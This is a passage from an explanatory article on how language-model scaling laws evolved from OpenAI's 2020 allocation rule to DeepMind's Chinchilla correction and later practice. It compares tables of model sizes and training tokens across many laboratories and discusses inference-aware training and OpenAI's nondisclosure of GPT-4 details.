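Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, shared Almeida's post and said the error had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on models that were too large and undertrained. The Chinese article's headline turned this into a "trillion", without a unit. The article also reported that French models learn some grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones, but that figure came from a reader's comment under Almeida's post. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites a peer-reviewed comparison that found French less efficient.

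DeepMind's formula, with the corrected constants, gives a more modest estimate. For any model, it predicts the loss and the least compute that could have reached the same loss with a better split between model size and training data.

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Compute used, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 1.6 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 2 times |
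| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | about 2.9 times |
| GPT-3's compute under OpenAI's rule | 443 billion | 118 billion | about 4.5 times |
| A model split like RoBERTa | 355 million | 2 trillion | about 11 times |

These figures are rough, because the formula describes DeepMind's text and training methods. RoBERTa was also a different kind of language model, and it was trained on the same text many times. Still, the largest models used considerably more compute than they needed. OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute by training a model of about 41 billion parameters, which would also have cost far less to run.

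But not all developers had a better rule before 2020. Some, like Facebook with RoBERTa, trained small models for so long that much of the compute brought little improvement. OpenAI's paper led them away from that practice, but too far in the other direction. OpenAI itself avoided much of the possible loss by making GPT-3 smaller than its rule recommended. The rule is to blame for every oversized model only if developers used it to choose their models' sizes, and the evidence from GPT-3 and Gopher is mixed.

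### Who noticed before DeepMind published

Checking the rule would have taken little compute. Each of the 2024 experiments with a constant learning rate took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or one two-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and the tuning took a further, slightly larger amount. Any laboratory training models of GPT-3's size had enough compute to do this in 2020, so several could have found the flaw and kept quiet, though there is little evidence that any did.

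The doubts with the most reliable dates are the cautions that OpenAI's own researchers published in their two 2020 papers. These cautions are strong evidence that OpenAI knew its rule might fail, but nothing in them suggests that anyone had identified the faults or calculated a better exponent.

Almeida's account is some evidence that OpenAI had not found the error. According to the Chinese summary, he and others vaguely sensed that something was wrong, but he did not see the bug. He was recalling this years later, and the article's readers got it second-hand. The account is slightly more credible because it doesn't flatter him, but it is only weak evidence of what colleagues on other projects knew.

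Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said in a question session in September 2021 that GPT-4 would use much more compute than GPT-3 without being much larger. Under OpenAI's 2020 rule, most of the extra compute should have gone into a larger model. If the report is accurate, OpenAI was planning to depart from its rule six months before DeepMind published a new one.

The remark is weak evidence that OpenAI had corrected the law. The report of it comes from an attendee's notes, which were later withdrawn, though the withdrawal doesn't show whether they were accurate. OpenAI also did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in 2023, so outsiders could not check the remark against the finished model. Altman may have had a better allocation rule in mind, but he may equally have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, or expected to spend the additional compute on training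 after the main run. Neither of those reasons would have required OpenAI to measure the best ratio of model size to training data.

The numbers are firmer for Anthropic, which Kaplan and Amodei had helped to found. In December 2021 it described models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained on about 400 billion tokens. The largest had 7.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. The same compute would have gone to a model with roughly 160 to 260 billion parameters under OpenAI's rule, or about 32 billion parameters and 650 billion tokens under DeepMind's. Anthropic was clearly closer to DeepMind's rule, three months before DeepMind published it.

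That makes the numbers moderate evidence that Anthropic had stopped relying on the 2020 rule, and weaker evidence that it knew the new one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic used the same number of tokens for models of different sizes. A smaller GPT-3 model, with 13 billion parameters, received 23 tokens per parameter in 2020, and nobody takes this as proof that OpenAI knew the right ratio. Anthropic was also studying how to make models behave as helpful assistants, which meant adapting and running them repeatedly. A model with 52 billion parameters was much more practical for this than one with 200 billion. If Anthropic had trusted a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it could have made the model even smaller.

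The claim that Google staff had spotted the flaw internally has the least support. There seems to be no public first-hand statement that gives a name, a date and a description of what they found. Dieleman's comment is not such a statement, because he was discussing the history in 2026 and did not claim that DeepMind had known early. Google trained T5 on about 90 tokens per parameter, but published it before OpenAI's rule existed, so T5 cannot have been a correction of that rule. Some people at Google may well have suspected that GPT-3 needed more text, but if so, their suspicion had not changed DeepMind's plans by the time DeepMind began training Gopher.

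## What other laboratories did with the two papers

From 2021 to 2024, developers outside OpenAI and DeepMind trained language models on 0.2 to about 2,700 tokens per parameter. They used at most about three tokens per parameter for models designed before DeepMind's March 2022 paper, and about 20 or more for all the later models in this table.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
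|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 2021 | 207 billion | 42 billion | 0.2 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 2021 | 245 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | 2022 | 137 billion | 432 billion | 3.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| OPT | Meta | 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion (planned) | 1.7 |
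| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |
| LLaMA, largest | Meta | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| LLaMA, smallest | Meta | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 |
| Cerebras-GPT, largest | Cerebras | 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
| DeepSeek LLM, largest | DeepSeek | 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 30 |
| TinyLlama | Academic project | 2024 | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2,700 |
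| Llama 3, largest | Meta | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3, smallest | Meta | 2024 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,900 |

The figures for PanGu-α, Yuan and LaMDA come from a comparison in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which infers LaMDA's token count from its reported compute. OPT and BLOOM came out after DeepMind's paper, but their developers had already chosen the models' sizes.

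### Copies of GPT-3

The teams' own accounts suggest that most of the low ratios came from copying GPT-3, not from applying OpenAI's allocation rule.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jurassic-1 in August 2021. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) describes its two models as baselines inspired by GPT-3. The company matched two of GPT-3's sizes, trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, and took its learning rates and batch sizes from OpenAI's paper. The larger model has 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3, almost exactly the number that its bigger vocabulary adds.

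Lieber and colleagues at AI21 departed from GPT-3's design on the basis of a theory about the network's shape. By that theory, a model of this size should have about 80 layers. GPT-3 has 96, and AI21 used 76. They give no similar calculation for the split between parameters and tokens.

Tokens per parameter is only a rough measure, because a token can hold more text in one model than in another. Jurassic-1's vocabulary includes whole phrases, so it needs 28% fewer tokens than GPT-3 for the same English text. Its 300 billion tokens therefore hold about as much text as 420 billion of GPT-3's, which would raise the ratio from 1.7 to about 2.4. Jurassic-1 and GPT-3 had the same average score, 66.7%, on ten tasks attempted without examples. An online commentator, in *New GPT-3 competitor*, was surprised that AI21 had gone so little beyond GPT-3, since earlier trends suggested a successor at least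 ten times larger.

Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model three times the size of GPT-3. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) say that the improvements from earlier increases in size compelled them to continue the trend. Their opening chart plots model size against time. They chose the learning rate by extrapolating from the rates OpenAI had used for GPT-3's different sizes, but they report no calculation of the best model size for their compute.

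This was probably not for lack of expertise. Rewon Child, who had co-written OpenAI's scaling-law paper, worked on the model at Nvidia, as did Mostofa Patwary from the Baidu study. For the same compute, OpenAI's rule would have given roughly 650 to 920 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, so Megatron-Turing NLG, like GPT-3, was smaller than the rule implied. DeepMind's rule of thumb would have given about 85 billion.

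Meta copied GPT-3 for a different reason: OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters, and Meta wanted researchers to be able to study a model like it. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, therefore aimed to match GPT-3's sizes and performance, and a different split between parameters and tokens would have made their models less like GPT-3. They had only about 180 billion tokens of text but planned the learning rate schedule for 300 billion, which meant repeating much of the text.

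Kaplan and colleagues recommended very large models and "a relatively modest amount of data" in the abstract of their 2020 paper, so anyone who opened it would have seen the advice. It may well have made these teams more comfortable with GPT-3's proportions, but none of them describes using the rule to choose a model's size. PanGu-α is the only early model in the table that was larger than the size the rule gives for its compute, and it was at least 50% larger.

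### How BigScience chose BLOOM's size

The multilingual model BLOOM is the best-documented case of an outside group using OpenAI's method. It was built by BigScience, an open research collaboration with many of its lead researchers at the AI company Hugging Face. BigScience had 18 weeks on 384 Nvidia A100 processors, plus some spares, in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

Le Scao and colleagues assumed that each processor would perform 100 trillion useful operations per second, which gave them a compute budget of 4,838 petaflop-days. They lowered this to 4,500 to allow for faults and delays. The reduced budget was still about 23% larger than GPT-3's.

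To find the best use of their compute budget, they trained a series of smaller English-language models and fitted their own scaling law. Loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.046, close to OpenAI's figure. Extended to the full budget, the fit predicted that the best model would have 392 billion parameters and be trained on 165 billion tokens, or about 0.4 tokens per parameter.

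The team treated these figures as limits, with a maximum of 392 billion parameters and a minimum of 165 billion tokens. It then set a target of 300 to 400 billion tokens, because with fewer the model might not have been trained on enough text in the rarer languages. With that many tokens, the compute budget allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters, according to the formula C ≈ 6·N·D.

The team made the remaining design choices on engineering grounds. It measured the speed of 20 configurations and picked three finalists, two with 178 billion parameters and one with 176 billion. It rejected one of the larger designs because its internal proportions were unusual. Of the remaining two, it chose the 176-billion-parameter design, which was 3% faster and had 70 layers instead of 82, so it would also respond more quickly.

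The scaling law therefore influenced BLOOM's size but did not determine it. The team concluded from the law that a model of 176 billion parameters was not too large for the budget, which was wrong by DeepMind's later measurements. Concern for rare languages then led the team towards more text and a smaller model.

That concern probably saved a lot of compute. With the corrected constants, DeepMind's formula implies that BLOOM used about 1.5 times the compute it needed to reach its loss, and that the plan with 392 billion parameters would have used about 3.3 times what it needed. The formula describes DeepMind's mostly English text, so these figures are only rough for a multilingual model.

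DeepMind published its rule while BLOOM was training. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the team had planned one pass through its 341 billion tokens, and responded to the new paper by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text. By DeepMind's formula, this would have lowered the loss by only about 0.003 nats per token. The team could do little more, since it could not shrink a model that was already training.

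Knowing DeepMind's rule earlier might not have helped much either. Le Scao and colleagues calculated that under this rule, they should have used about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. They had about a third of that much text, and doubted they could have found enough good text in so many languages.

The team said its result agreed with OpenAI's because it had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The 2024 experiments described earlier suggest that other parts of the method mattered more. Whatever the cause, this well-equipped team, working openly, had fitted its own law almost two years after OpenAI and reached much the same wrong answer.

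### The first models designed after Chinchilla

Meta published LLaMA in February 2023, eleven months after DeepMind's paper. Its largest model was nearly a public copy of Chinchilla, with 65 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and the same 80 layers and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) say in *LLaMA* that DeepMind's scaling laws inspired their approach. They used only publicly available text. The largest model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 processors.

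The smaller models drew more attention. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the training compute and less than a tenth of the parameters. DeepMind's rule cannot fully explain this result, because its formula predicts a slightly higher loss for this model than for GPT-3, by about 0.04 nats per token. Better training text and improvements in network design since 2020 probably made up the difference.

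Cerebras followed the rule more literally, training a family of models at about 20 tokens per parameter. Joel Hestness, who had worked on the earlier Baidu study, co-wrote the paper, *Cerebras-GPT* (2023). *Cerebras-GPT* also reports tests of other ratios on three small models, with 111 million to 590 million parameters. The lowest losses came at 20 to 30 tokens per parameter, but the loss hardly changed between 20 and 40. Most of the differences were no larger than the 0.35% variation between repeated runs. The experiment supports 20 as a reasonable choice on the Pile, Cerebras's training text, but does not show that it is better than 30.

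Google confirmed Chinchilla's finding in its *PaLM 2 Technical Report* of May 2023. Its researchers trained models at four compute budgets, from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The original PaLM, which Google had described the year before, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. The largest PaLM 2 model, whose size Google did not publish, was significantly smaller but used more training compute.

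In January 2024 DeepSeek refitted the laws for its first large language models. It measured model size by the number of operations per token, which includes computation that a parameter count misses. The best model size grew with compute as C^0.524, and the best number of training tokens as C^0.476. On an earlier version of DeepSeek's training text, the exponent for model size was only 0.450, so a laboratory that changed its data would need to refit the laws.

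### Why developers went past 20 tokens per parameter

DeepMind's rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. Touvron and colleagues objected that it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Under the rule, a model with 10 billion parameters would be trained on about 200 billion tokens, yet their smallest model, with about 7 billion parameters, was still improving after a trillion tokens.

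Nikhil Sardana and colleagues turned this objection into a formula in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). Running a finished model takes only about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six in training. If users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total is

total compute = 6·N·D + 2·N·T

The developer then looks for the values of N and D that reach the desired loss with the lowest total. The more tokens the model will serve, the smaller it should be and the longer it should be trained.

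The table applies this to a model of 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Each smaller model has enough extra training text to reach the same loss, according to DeepMind's formula, again with the corrected constants. Compute is in units of 10²² operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total with 1 trillion tokens served | Total with 10 trillion tokens served |
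|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 43 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 15.3 |
| 5 billion | 500 billion | 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 billion | 1.7 trillion | 570 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

The model with 7 billion parameters takes only about 5% more compute to train than the one with 10 billion, and it saves that much compute after serving about 100 billion tokens. A million users would reach that total in 100 days at 1,000 tokens each per day. The 3-billion-parameter model saves compute overall only with very heavy use. A model with fewer than about 1.5 billion parameters could not reach the same loss with any amount of training text.

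Counting operations probably understates the advantage of small models. Lieber and colleagues point out that generating answers one token at a time leaves processors underused. A smaller model also needs less memory, and Touvron and colleagues could run their 13-billion-parameter model on a single processor.

DeepMind's formula may overestimate the benefit of very long training. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that they kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text would help at extreme ones. *TinyLlama* (2024) cites a similar doubt about whether DeepMind's formula holds for small models with long training. Its authors built their model partly to explore that range, and it did better than existing open models of similar size.

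### Llama 3

Meta applied both kinds of reasoning to its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it chose a nearly compute-optimal size for the largest model and trained the smaller ones for much longer than was compute-optimal.

To choose the size of the largest model, Meta repeated DeepMind's fixed-budget experiment on its own text. It trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. The best number of tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the budget in operations. Extrapolating this trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the largest budget tested, gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

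These figures are less precise than they look. Meta's published constants, 0.29 and 0.53, give only about 10.5 trillion tokens for this budget, which would leave enough compute for about 600 billion parameters. The resulting ratio is close to DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter. Rounding explains much of the discrepancy, since even the third decimal place of an exponent matters over such a long extrapolation, but apparently not all of it.

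The choice made little difference to the loss, though. Meta noticed that the curves of loss against model size became flatter around their lowest points as the compute budget grew, so a range of sizes would give about the same loss. By DeepMind's corrected formula, the losses of the two plans differ by about 0.001 nats per token. The model with 600 billion parameters would have needed about 50% more compute to run, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller one.

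The smallest Llama 3 model is the clearer example of long training. Meta trained this 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than Chinchilla's training took. DeepMind's formula implies that a model with 34 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of that compute. But the larger model would have needed more than four times as much compute for each token it served. Counting both training and serving, the smaller model uses less compute once it has served more than about 11 or 12 trillion tokens.

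That is a lot of text for one company to serve, but Meta released the model for anyone to download, so it paid for the training while many other organisations saved on running costs. Meta's simpler justification, in its report, is that the small models perform better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to run.

### Practice in 2025

By 2025, developers of open models were using even more tokens per parameter. Alibaba reported that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 1,100 tokens per parameter for the largest dense model, which uses all of its about 32 billion parameters on every token, and about 60,000 for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

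Many of the largest open models by then used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The ratio of training tokens to parameters therefore depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens amount to 22 per parameter, or 400 per active parameter. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 15 tokens per parameter, or 480 per active parameter.

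The second count is the better guide to compute, because the active parameters largely determine how much each token takes, both in training and afterwards. But the parameters a given token doesn't use still improve the model, and neither ratio can be compared directly with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Developers of such models have to fit new scaling laws that include the share of parameters in use.

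Models also generate more tokens in use now, because many newer ones write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Under Sardana and colleagues' formula, this strengthens the case for training smaller models for longer.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, presents accurate loss prediction as one of the project's main achievements. The company fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used this fit to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and reports that the prediction was close. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems.

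The same report withholds the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It gives the general form of the scaling law but none of the fitted constants, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. A competitor could learn that such forecasts worked over four orders of magnitude of compute, but not what ratio of tokens to parameters OpenAI had chosen.

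In 2020 OpenAI published the constants, the allocation rule and its own doubts about both. By 2023 it had much more to lose from publishing such details, because it was selling access to its models and ChatGPT had drawn strong competitors into the market. Without the constants, outsiders cannot check the forecast as they checked DeepMind's.

Meta, by contrast, published its scaling law for Llama 3, along with a two-step method for predicting benchmark scores before training. The first step uses the training compute to predict how much probability the model will assign to the correct answers. The second step converts this into a score, using a curve fitted partly to older models. Meta reports that the method only slightly underestimated the largest model's result on one benchmark of science questions.

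### Who gained most

OpenAI probably gained more from its 2020 paper than any other laboratory. The scaling laws had helped it justify the spending on GPT-3 before it published them. Most other laboratories seem to have waited for GPT-3 and then copied its proportions, so the published formulas were of little use to them. BigScience did use the paper's method, but would have wasted more compute if it had followed the result exactly.

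Laboratories that followed the 2022 paper did better. DeepMind had paid for more than 400 experimental runs and for Chinchilla. Within a year, Meta had trained a comparable model on public text. It then gave researchers the model's parameters, whereas DeepMind had not released Chinchilla's. DeepMind's parent company also benefited from the paper's scaling rule, through PaLM 2, but its competitors could now use the rule too.

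The rule to train on more text favours companies that can collect and clean trillions of tokens, and BigScience could not have followed it fully even with enough compute. People who only wanted to run a model still benefited, because the new models were smaller for the same quality.

Without OpenAI's paper, some form of the 2020 laws would probably have appeared within a year. The MIT group had already published a joint formula for parameters and data, and any team planning a model as expensive as GPT-3 would have had a strong reason to measure the effect of compute. A convincing test at GPT-3's scale might have taken longer, because someone would have had to be willing to pay for it.

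It is harder to judge when another laboratory would have made the 2022 correction. The necessary experiments were cheap, but nobody else published them in the 26 months between the two papers, and the BigScience team's own fit reproduced the old result. An independent correction in late 2022 or 2023 seems likely, though this is a guess. Even without a new law, companies that served models to many users would have had a reason to train smaller models for longer, and they would then have seen that the loss was still falling, as Meta did with its 7-billion-parameter model.
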